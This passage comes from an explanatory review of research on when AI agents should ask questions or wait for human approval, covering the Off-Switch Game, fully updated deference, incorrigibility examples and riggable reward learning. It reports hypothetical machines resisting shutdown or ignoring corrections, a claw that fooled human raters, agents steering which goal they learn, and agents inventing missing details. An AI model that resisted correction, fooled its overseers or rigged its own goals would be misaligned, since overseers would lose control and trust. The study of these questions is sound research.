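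Allowing corrections changed REVOIR's behavior as the sum predicts. With the largest word allowance, its questions per conversation fell from 5.6 to 2.6, with 1.3 corrections and no loss of correctness. REIGN's questions fell from 9.1 to 8.5, with 1.7 corrections. With the smallest allowance, though, REVOIR's questions and corrections totaled 2.2, slightly more than the 1.9 questions it asked when it couldn't be corrected.

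Thinking longer did not make models better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4-mini to reason and then either ask or answer, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers infer that models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to consider whether the user could tell them something useful. That is plausible, but longer reasoning might also commit a model to one interpretation of the question, which would produce the same behavior. Asking less can also be the right choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking when users could correct it, which is often best under the value-of-information calculation.

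### Do models ask about the facts that matter?

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models can tell useful questions from useless ones. They wrote 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses, in which the requester knows facts missing from the records. A solver calculates how much each fact matters. Learning a fact has no value if the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true.

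In one task, a 10:00 return deadline matters for vehicle 1, but a similar deadline for vehicle 2 doesn't. In another, the true price of glucose syrup lowers a candy maker's best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so a planner loses nothing by not knowing the price.

The models hardly distinguished between the two kinds of fact. Before submitting a first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't. The fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost nothing. Even the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, submitted an unworkable first plan on 58% of tasks. When the researchers supplied every fact at the start, the four models failed on only 5% to 28% of tasks, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning.

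Asking more did not solve the problem. In most of the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions each time but learned only 37% of the relevant facts, and it was no more likely to learn a relevant fact than a lookalike. Other tests have found that models ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes one in which all ten models tended to do this, and did so more as conversations went on. It describes another in which agents made up missing details instead of asking for them.

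### Training an assistant to ask better questions

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask people what they want in an image. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

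Training improved the model's questions but not its guesses. When allowed one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details, up from 27.7% before training. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 13.6%, slightly less than the untrained model's 14.8%.

When trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details than when they had to ask the full number. The likely reason is that they had no control over the number of questions throughout training, so they never practiced deciding whether another one was worthwhile.

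In one study, 76 people each described a target image, answered as many questions as they liked, and received a generated image. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions per image, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their images were also closer to the targets. But the questions and replies were longer, and the total number of words exchanged rose from 195 to 267, so counting questions alone would overstate how much effort the training saved.

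### Using the answers

Asking a good question helps an agent only if it can act on the answer. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* with a version of Battleship. On each turn, a player either fires at a square on an 8 × 8 grid or asks a yes-or-no question of a partner who can see the ships. The player has 15 questions and 40 shots. The researchers recorded 126 games among 42 people, then had language models play on the same boards.

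The models received three aids. One picks the most informative of several questions, and another picks the square most likely to contain a ship. The third decides between asking and firing by looking one step ahead. It estimates the best shot's chance of hitting after the answer, multiplies this by 0.95 to allow for the delay, and chooses to ask if the result is higher than the chance of a hit now. If the best shot has a 50% chance of hitting and a question would raise this to 60% on average, the player should ask, because 0.95 × 60% = 57%.

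Better questions alone raised the targeting scores of Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. With all three aids, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782, while GPT-5 scored 0.716 unaided. Llama-4-Scout then beat people in about 82% of matched games and beat GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. The third aid also stopped the weaker models from using up their questions at the start of the game.

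These gains depend on calculating the chance of a hit, which a program can do in Battleship by generating boards that fit the answers so far. It is much harder to generate a fair sample of what a person might want.

### Scoring the decision to ask

A designer who wants to compare assistants needs a measure that counts both mistakes and interruptions. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, proposed one for household robots:

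clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

The test used simulated residents over several days. Each hour, the robot saw part of what the resident was doing and could ask about their aim or the specific help they needed. Some prompted policies asked constantly, while others rarely asked even when unsure. The policies that learned from experience often asked a lot at first and less as they learned more about the resident.

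Under the formula, the more accurate a robot is without asking, the more its accuracy must rise to justify the same number of questions. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.6. If it asks one question every two steps, it has to be right more than 90% of the time to improve its score. A robot that starts at 30% and asks at the same rate only has to exceed 45%. The first robot therefore has to gain more than 30 percentage points and the second more than 15, even if the resident finds their questions equally annoying. He and colleagues also note that the measure penalizes every question equally, however much it burdens the resident.

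Their main learned policy trained on a different reward, which can discourage even free questions. The robot earns 1 for acting correctly without asking and −1 for acting wrongly. If a question costs c, the robot earns 1 − c for asking when it needed to and −c for asking when it didn't. Let p be the chance that it would be right without asking. The expected reward is 2p − 1 for acting and 1 − p − c for asking, so to maximize that step's reward, the robot should ask only if p is less than (2 − c)/3. If questions are free, a robot with a 70% chance of being right should act, even though asking could prevent a mistake in the other 30% of cases, because it gets no credit for succeeding after an unnecessary question.

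### Simulated users and the missing score

Most of these results come from language models playing the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people check a sample of their conversations. The people agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected, so real users might make fewer corrections. They also preferred one answer over the other in 57 of 96 pairs, and the model judge agreed with them in 41 of those. This is a fairly weak check on the judge, since its scores for the best methods differ by only one or two hundredths.

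Real people may also give less useful corrections than simulated users do. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the requester. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to fix it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. An assistant that expects every correction to explain what went wrong will act too readily.

Looking only one step ahead also causes trouble here. In one of the vehicle-routing tasks, a 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference to a planner who knows only the records, but it matters once the planner knows the other missing facts. A one-step assistant would therefore see no reason to ask about the limit at the start. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) adds that the value of a question in a long task should depend on when the agent asks it, an effect that tests with a single decision can't measure.

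Someone also has to decide how to score the task. On CondAmbigQA, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did best by asking nothing and covering several possible meanings in its answer. Its answer to the Santa question named five actors, each from a different version of the story. The grader did not penalize length, so asking the user a question had very little value by that score. A user who wanted one name might value a question more, but no calculation based on the grader's score could show this. Dong and colleagues also chose the values in the guessing game, where they made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal. If they had made it worth a hundred times as much, an assistant with the same beliefs would have had reason to ask patients more questions.

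## Deciding when to wait for human approval

An assistant that waits for approval lets a person cancel its plan or switch it off, whereas one that only asks a question still makes the final decision itself. A utility-based agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued that an agent unsure of what a person wants has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the person's decision gives it information about this.

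### The Off-Switch Game

In the Off-Switch Game, a machine is considering a single act. The person knows the act's utility, U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine tries to maximize the person's utility and has three options:

- act at once, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the act and wait, which yields U if the person allows it and 0 if the person switches the machine off

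Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking's utility for her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it proposes the hotel and waits, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because Alice's veto avoids a 40% chance of a booking that would lose 20 on average.

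If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The assistant should still wait, but it gains only 0.5.

Let G be the chance that the act is good multiplied by its average benefit when good, and L the chance that it is bad multiplied by its average loss when bad. Acting at once is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is worth G. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is therefore the smaller of G and L. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine is uncertain whether the act is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with the person's decision as the free observation.

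The argument depends on the person's decision being related to U. Suppose lightning would destroy the assistant's power supply 40% of the time, regardless of what the hotel was worth to Alice. In the first hotel example, waiting through the storm would then be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6. The assistant should therefore protect itself from lightning but let Alice use the switch.

### People who make mistakes

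Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. She might lie or deceive herself, or the assistant might mishear her. Waiting is now worth (1 − ε) × G − ε × L.

| Range of possible utilities | Booking at once | Waiting, with no errors | Waiting, with error rate ε | Highest error rate at which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 18 − 26ε | about 31% |
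| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 − 41ε | about 1.2% |

If Alice gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, an assistant that is already fairly sure she wants the hotel should therefore book it without asking. Neth argues that this error rate is realistic and that the threshold would be even lower for a more confident assistant.

Doubling every utility leaves the threshold unchanged, but making the possible losses larger than the gains raises it. If the average loss on an unwanted booking in the second case were 100 instead of 5, waiting would be better up to an error rate of about 20%. A machine that gives enough weight to rare disasters will therefore wait even for a person who often makes mistakes.

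Whether a machine gives enough weight to people's possible objections depends on its prior. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine that was confident people wouldn't mind might go ahead without asking. The Off-Switch Game was meant to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly in advance, but when people make mistakes, designers have to get the prior right instead.

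Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The chance of approval is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. For this model, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact point at which waiting stops being worthwhile. If the machine's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when

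|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

With σ = 20 and β = 10, the machine should wait if μ is between −20 and 20, act if μ is higher, and switch itself off if μ is lower. If it learns enough to halve σ, the range for waiting shrinks to between −5 and 5.

Sometimes people would want a machine to act without waiting for approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also warn designers against making a machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies. The added uncertainty would make the machine more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the harm would grow with the number of actions it had to choose from.

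People can also look less reliable than they are. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note that someone forced to choose between options they can't compare may answer differently each time. A machine that mistakes these reversals for errors will have less reason to wait for that person's approval.

### Why deferring is different from learning

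Neth's result is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that an agent can still choose any of its original acts after receiving free information. Alice's answer is free and informative, but an assistant that waits for approval has to follow it, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Suppose the range is −10 to 90 and Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time. If she says no, there is still about a 15.5% chance that she wants the hotel. Booking it is then worth 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.8, while not booking is worth 0. An assistant that was free to choose would therefore book the hotel whatever she said, so hearing her answer and then choosing is worth 40, the same as booking without asking. Waiting and obeying is worth only 39.7, because it rules out booking after a "no".

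Good's theorem therefore holds, but it guarantees only that the assistant has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer, which it may still ignore. The difference between hearing her answer and following it doesn't show up in the original game because Alice never makes mistakes there, so the assistant would never want to overrule her. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes or doubt how they update their beliefs may not want to hear the answer at all.

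### Asking many times

The original game also assumes that asking does not itself reduce Alice's utility and that the machine makes only one proposal. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes both assumptions. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games, and a corrigible machine is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In the confident hotel case, asking is no longer worthwhile if it reduces Alice's utility by more than 0.5. These losses add up over many requests, so a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be of little use.

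Repeated proposals create a different problem, because they can give the machine a reason to ignore an order to shut down. In one of Freedman and Gleave's examples, a machine has 100 rounds and two possible acts, one worth −1 each time and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad act, and the person tells it to shut down. The machine learns that this act is bad, but it still has 99 rounds in which the other act might be good. So it stays on, does nothing for the moment, and proposes the other act next.

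Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this example. A person who wants to hear another proposal can now say so, and "shut down" means that no available act is worth doing. But the fix again assumes that the person doesn't make mistakes, and people find long plans harder to judge than single acts. Breaking a plan into small steps makes each step easier to judge, but the machine has to ask more questions.

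Freedman and Gleave found that machines that disobeyed in these examples usually paused or looked for more information, and rarely went ahead with the act the person had just rejected. A designer might accept such disobedience, as long as the machine still treats a rejection as good evidence that the act is bad.

### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a machine may have a reason to act without approval even if the person never reasons badly and asking carries no penalty.

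In the main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The code is equally likely to be of an old or a new type, and the person's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only the assistant knows the type of code, and only the person knows the version.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code from its request. The person should then approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best joint plan is for the assistant to run old code at once and ask only about new code. The person then knows that any code they are asked about is new, so they can allow it on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

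Garber and colleagues proved that always waiting for approval is among the best plans if the machine's observations add nothing to what the person already knows, and that never waiting is among the best plans if the person's observations add nothing to the machine's. When neither condition holds, giving the person more information can make the machine wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best plan was to always wait when the person could see only the first digit of the version number. When the person could see the whole number, the best average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3, but achieving this required the machine to run one type of code without asking.

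Better communication can also reduce waiting if the assistant can send only short messages. But if it can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always wait without loss.

These plans work only if people understand what a request means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case where they don't. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf when its sensors detect a failing bracket. The stack will probably topple, for an expected loss of 840. The operator can't see the bracket. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard like this and values a safe retrieval at 430. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change her mind, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

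If the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she will infer the hazard from the request and stop the robot. The robot doesn't know whether its operator would object to the risk. It should ask if the chance that she would is greater than the loss from asking divided by the harm avoided, which is 100/840, or about 12%. Tong sets the chance at 50%, so asking is clearly worthwhile. The robot could also avoid the accident by cancelling the retrieval itself, but the model doesn't include that option.

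The theorems about waiting also assume a single machine. Agrawal and colleagues proved that two machines that would each wait when working alone will also wait when working together, provided the utility of both acts is the sum of their separate utilities. If the utilities don't add up this way, one or both machines may stop waiting.

### Uncertainty with nothing left to learn

Michael Cohen argues in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* that uncertainty about human preferences does not by itself make a machine cautious. An agent that expects to learn no more about its utility function will act on the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. With utilities ranging from −40 to 60 and no way to consult Alice, the assistant books the hotel because the average is 10, just as it would if it were certain the booking was worth 10.

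Cohen therefore suggests that designers consider expected information gain about the utility function instead of uncertainty. This is closer to what matters, but the information can still be worthless. If Alice's utility were equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 110, asking how much she liked the hotel could provide many bits of information, but the assistant would book it whatever she said.

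Benavoli and colleagues proved that a machine that learns preferences from a fallible person must represent its uncertainty about that person's utility function to remain under supervision. A machine that relies on a single best guess assigns no value to correction.

### Fully updated deference

As a machine learns what people want, its reason to wait for them disappears. This is the basis of an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, which aimed it at the approach of Russell's group at Berkeley. The argument goes as follows:

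1. A machine starts with a prior over utility functions and a model of how people's behavior depends on the true one.
2. It lets people correct it because their corrections are evidence about the true function.
3. It could get the same evidence by watching people or studying records, without giving anyone a veto.
4. After learning all it can, it will act on the average of the remaining candidates, and correction will have no further value to it.
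5. A machine that foresees this has a reason to avoid being shut down now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the machine's only source of information is the person's use of the switch. They acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

The hotel example shows why the assistant might prefer reading Alice's travel records to waiting for her approval. If the booking's value to her ranges from −40 to 60 and her answers are wrong 2% of the time, waiting is worth about 17.5. If the records would reveal exactly how much she values the hotel, reading them and then deciding is worth 18. Alice loses nothing if the assistant interprets the records correctly. But if it concludes that the booking is worth 20 to her when the truth is −20, it will book the hotel and treat her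 objection as a mistake.

*Astral Codex Ten* describes a more extreme hypothetical, an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. The AI isn't sure which color that is, so it has a reason to ask. But no answer about color could show it that people don't want the paperclips.

Defenders of utility uncertainty reply that this isn't a separate problem. If the machine's prior includes the true utility function and its beliefs are accurate, then when it expects a shutdown to make people worse off, it is probably right, and resisting serves their interests. If it is wrong, its beliefs are at fault, and false beliefs can undermine almost any design.

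Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took a similar view in the discussion below Cohen's post. Shah doesn't find the argument from full updating very compelling and thinks the real difficulties come earlier. It is hard to write a prior that is sure to include the true utility function, and hard to decide how strongly a given behavior supports each candidate function, since no fact about the world determines this. Shah thinks that if designers could somehow solve both problems, the machine would prevent people from shutting it down but would still do what they wanted.

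Other researchers accept much of this reply but think the objection still matters. They had hoped that a machine willing to accept correction would protect people if its designers got the prior or the model of human behavior wrong. Utility uncertainty can't provide that protection indefinitely, because the machine uses the same prior and model to decide whether a correction is worth hearing. It can still help while the machine has a lot to learn, which may be long enough for designers to improve the prior and the model.

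The reply shows that full updating does no harm when the machine has the right prior and model. The objection is still strong against relying on utility uncertainty as a safeguard, because people most need a shutdown switch when the prior or the model is wrong.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of this kind of failure. A machine can choose a safe act worth 1 or a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows the risky act's value and can advise the machine. But there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the machine assigns the risky act a value of 2 or 54. If so, nothing it can learn from the person will make the safe act look better. In the 5% of cases where the error is present and the risky act is worth −50, the machine still takes the risky act. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average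 value, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the overall average is negative.

Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey. The faulty machine treats the command as evidence about which of its two values is right, and both favor going ahead. If the designer hard-codes obedience, the person can recommend the safe act and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one. The average payoff is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

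Hard-coding fails, however, if the machine can avoid receiving the command. Carey also considered rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward made it shut down even when it was working properly. With a reward equal to what it would otherwise have earned, it would still avoid the shutdown command for any small benefit.

Benavoli and colleagues propose that obeying a shutdown instruction should take strict priority over the machine's other goals, so that no amount of success at its task could make up for disobeying. An ordinary utility function can't express this, because a large enough gain on one goal can always outweigh a loss on another. They also warn that such a rule would be hard for a machine to learn from data about people's preferences.

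## Keeping the agent from steering what it learns about its goal

Good's theorem assumes that learning changes an agent's probabilities but not its utility function. Information about the agent's own goal can break this assumption. If a designer scores an agent by whatever goal it learns, the agent scores higher by learning an easy goal, so it has a reason to influence the answers it gets about its goal.

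*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2017 case in which researchers trained a robot claw using people's judgments of its behavior. They saw it from only one angle, and the claw learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object when it wasn't. The feedback was supposed to convey what people wanted, but the system could change the feedback by changing what they saw.

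### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues gave the founding analysis of this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. A reward function plays the same role as a utility function. In their setting, the agent has to learn its reward function while already acting on it.

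In the main example, a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

Let a history h be the full record of what the agent did and observed. A learning process ρ gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ), depending on the history. The value of a plan π is then

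V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h, ρ) × R(h),

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The plan affects the history, and the history affects which reward function does the scoring.

Armstrong and colleagues use two conditions to classify learning processes:

- A process is **uninfluenceable** if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, μ, and the history is just evidence about those facts: P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summing over environments.
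- A process is **unriggable** if the agent can't change the reward function it expects to learn. Let e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) × R be the average reward function after history h. Then Σ P(h | π) × e(h) must be the same for every plan π, starting from any point in the history.

A process that fails the second condition is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that when an agent conditionalizes, its possible new probabilities for a claim average out to its old one.

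The child follows the same rule in every case, but what the child believes about the parents decides which kind of process it is.

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
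| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is one fact to discover and the child can learn it from either of them, but if the child knows that they disagree, the child can pick a career by deciding which parent to ask.

The process in the middle case is influenceable, even though both parents offer the same odds. In the possible world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right goal depends on which parent the child asks, and no fact about that world fixes it beforehand. In a comment below Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests comparing an uninfluenceable process to a treatment that affects nobody, and an unriggable one to a treatment whose effects average out to zero.

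As *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out, that balance exists only if the two ways for the parents to disagree are equally likely. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and learns that she will say "doctor". Asking her is now worth 1, while asking the father is worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. If the parents had agreed in advance, the diary would have revealed both answers, and the child could not gain by choosing which parent to ask.

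Giving an agent a new ability can have the same effect. In *rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot grants access to any user who supplies the right password. The process is still sound if the bot can ask users for the password. But a bot that can send any message can tell every user the password and then let them all in.

### Losing out under every goal

A riggable process can make an agent choose an action that is worse by every goal it might have. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1. By the banker's reward function, asking the mother is worth 9 and asking the father is worth 10. By the doctor's, the values are 0 and 1. Asking the father is better by both, so a child who was only unsure which goal was right would ask him, whatever probability they gave to each. But the child in this example scores each option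 by the reward function that the parent's answer would select, and so asks the mother, because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward function it might learn. They also proved that any riggable process can be changed, just by reassigning the reward functions that the answers lead to, so that the agent's best plan is to accept such a loss.

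An unriggable process can still fail badly by letting the agent give itself an easier goal, as their chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. Each goal has a probability of 1/2 whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. An agent that wins half its games and can lose whenever it tries would raise its expected score from 0.5 to 1 by swapping.

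Armstrong and colleagues showed that, if the set of possible worlds can be changed, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same probabilities for every observation and the same best plans. The essay about the diary explains this with a ghost that has already chosen the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. The child should expect the same answers as from two parents with independent opinions, but now the ghost's choice determines the answer from either parent.

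The chess game can be reinterpreted in a similar way. Suppose a hidden referee has already decided which color the agent should want to win, and the swap changes only which side the agent plays. Every sequence of events is as likely as before, and the agent should still make the swap, but it is now choosing its side instead of its goal. So we can't tell from the probabilities alone whether an agent has manipulated its goal. A designer also has to specify which facts the goal should depend on.

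A reader's comment on *learning and manipulating learning*, an informal introduction to the same work, gives a more troubling example. Suppose an agent is certain from the start that its goal is to make its human teacher smile as much as possible. Nothing the agent does can change this goal, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. But the agent has a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The commenter concludes that this mathematical approach is probably a dead end. That seems too strong, because the fault is a badly chosen goal, which the condition was never meant to detect. Still, an uninfluenceable learning process doesn't guarantee that the agent won't interfere with people.

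### What the agents did in a small world

Armstrong and colleagues built the career example as a grid of 12 squares. The agent starts next to the father, with the mother two squares away in the other direction. One square holds money, worth 10 to a banker, and another holds a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The agent loses 0.1 with every move. It asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and if it asks neither, its reward function is an equal mix of the banker's and the doctor's.

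The researchers trained two agents by trial and error, repeating each setup 1,000 times. The standard agent adopts the first answer it hears. The counterfactual agent treats the mother's answer as correct whether or not it asks her. The researchers used her answer as the true goal when they compared the two.

| What the agent expects the parents to say | Standard agent's plan | Score by the goal it adopts | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
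|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say "banker", her answer contains no information, and the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent takes four extra moves to ask her. It already knows what she will say, but its goal doesn't become "banker" until she says it.

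When both parents are sure to say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking either of them, because an answer would commit it to a goal that yields at most 1. Without an answer, it still gives the banker's reward half weight, so it expects 5 from the money, minus 0.1 for the move, even though the money is worth nothing under the true goal.

When the answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It does well when the parents agree, but when they disagree it pursues the wrong goal and gets −0.3, so its average is 2.45.

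*Learning and manipulating learning* describes another way an agent might avoid an answer. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. It will accept the truthful guard's answer once it is 99% sure which guard that is. If it is 98% sure, expects that guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide, it has a reason to stop investigating. An agent may therefore have a reason to avoid crossing a confidence threshold if crossing it would change its goal.

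The gridworld is so small that anyone can work out its best plans by hand. The runs also show that an ordinary learning method finds these plans without anyone programming it to manipulate.

### Learning what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a goal written in an envelope to explain their proposed solution. If an agent is told to pursue the goal someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that goal. If it is told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own goal and put it in. They propose making the agent pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still add its own note, but that note isn't evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

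To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a default policy d in advance. For each possible environment, the agent works out what would have happened under the default and what the original process would have learned from it:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | d, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

The right side doesn't contain the agent's actual plan, so the new process is uninfluenceable. In the gridworld, the mother's answer counts as correct because the default was to walk straight to her.

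The usual way of calculating the value of information then works again. When the parents' answers are independent, the counterfactual agent expects 4.9 if it takes the money without asking and 5.0 if it asks the mother first, so asking is slightly better despite the extra walking. If each move lowered the total by more than 0.125, the agent should take the money without asking.

This repair requires the designer to settle the learning process before the agent starts, because a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designer also has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply them, which nobody knows how to do in general. The choice of default matters too, because if the default had been to visit the father, his answer would have counted as correct.

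*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares this repair with direct learning, the approach used in assistance games. In direct learning, the agent infers a person's hidden goal from their behavior. As in preference elicitation, what it concludes depends on the designer's model of how people answer, and experience alone can't correct that model. A counterfactual agent can avoid this problem by learning how people usually respond and predicting what they would have said under the default.

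Both methods give the agent an incentive to learn more about its goal. Designers usually want this, but the agent might get the information by forcefully interrogating someone. Both methods can also make an agent ignore a real correction. A direct learner will ignore a correction that its model classes as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may ignore one that nobody would have made under the default, such as a correction prompted by the agent's own actions.

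To keep corrections possible, the same work suggests that the agent should plan as though its present learning process will stay in place, even though people can replace it. An agent that plans this way has no reason to prevent the replacement. The simplest version appears in a gridworld where the agent's first reward function wrongly favors rocks over diamonds, and visiting the user corrects the mistake. A standard agent rewrites its reward function to value both and collects both. If an agent instead judges the future by its present reward function and foresees the correction, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it uses its present reward function but ignores the possible correction, it doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

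Researchers disagree about how much of this problem remains in assistance games. In the exchange recorded in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Rohin Shah argues that an agent playing such a game optimally can't rig its learning, judged by the game's own prior, because the true reward function is fixed from the start and the agent maximizes expected reward under that prior. Armstrong replies that some learning rules only look like a prior with updates. For example, an agent that starts at 50–50 between cake and death and then believes whatever the programmer says can rig its learning by influencing the programmer.

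Armstrong also argues that an agent can do harm without rigging anything. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. An agent that assumes people know their own goals needs a reward function that fits both facts. One such function favors giving heroin to anyone who has not yet had the chance to refuse, so the agent could force the drug on someone even while updating its beliefs correctly. Shah agrees that a bad prior or a bad model of behavior can cause this harm, and objects only to calling it rigging, which is a fair objection.

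### When the agent can change the person

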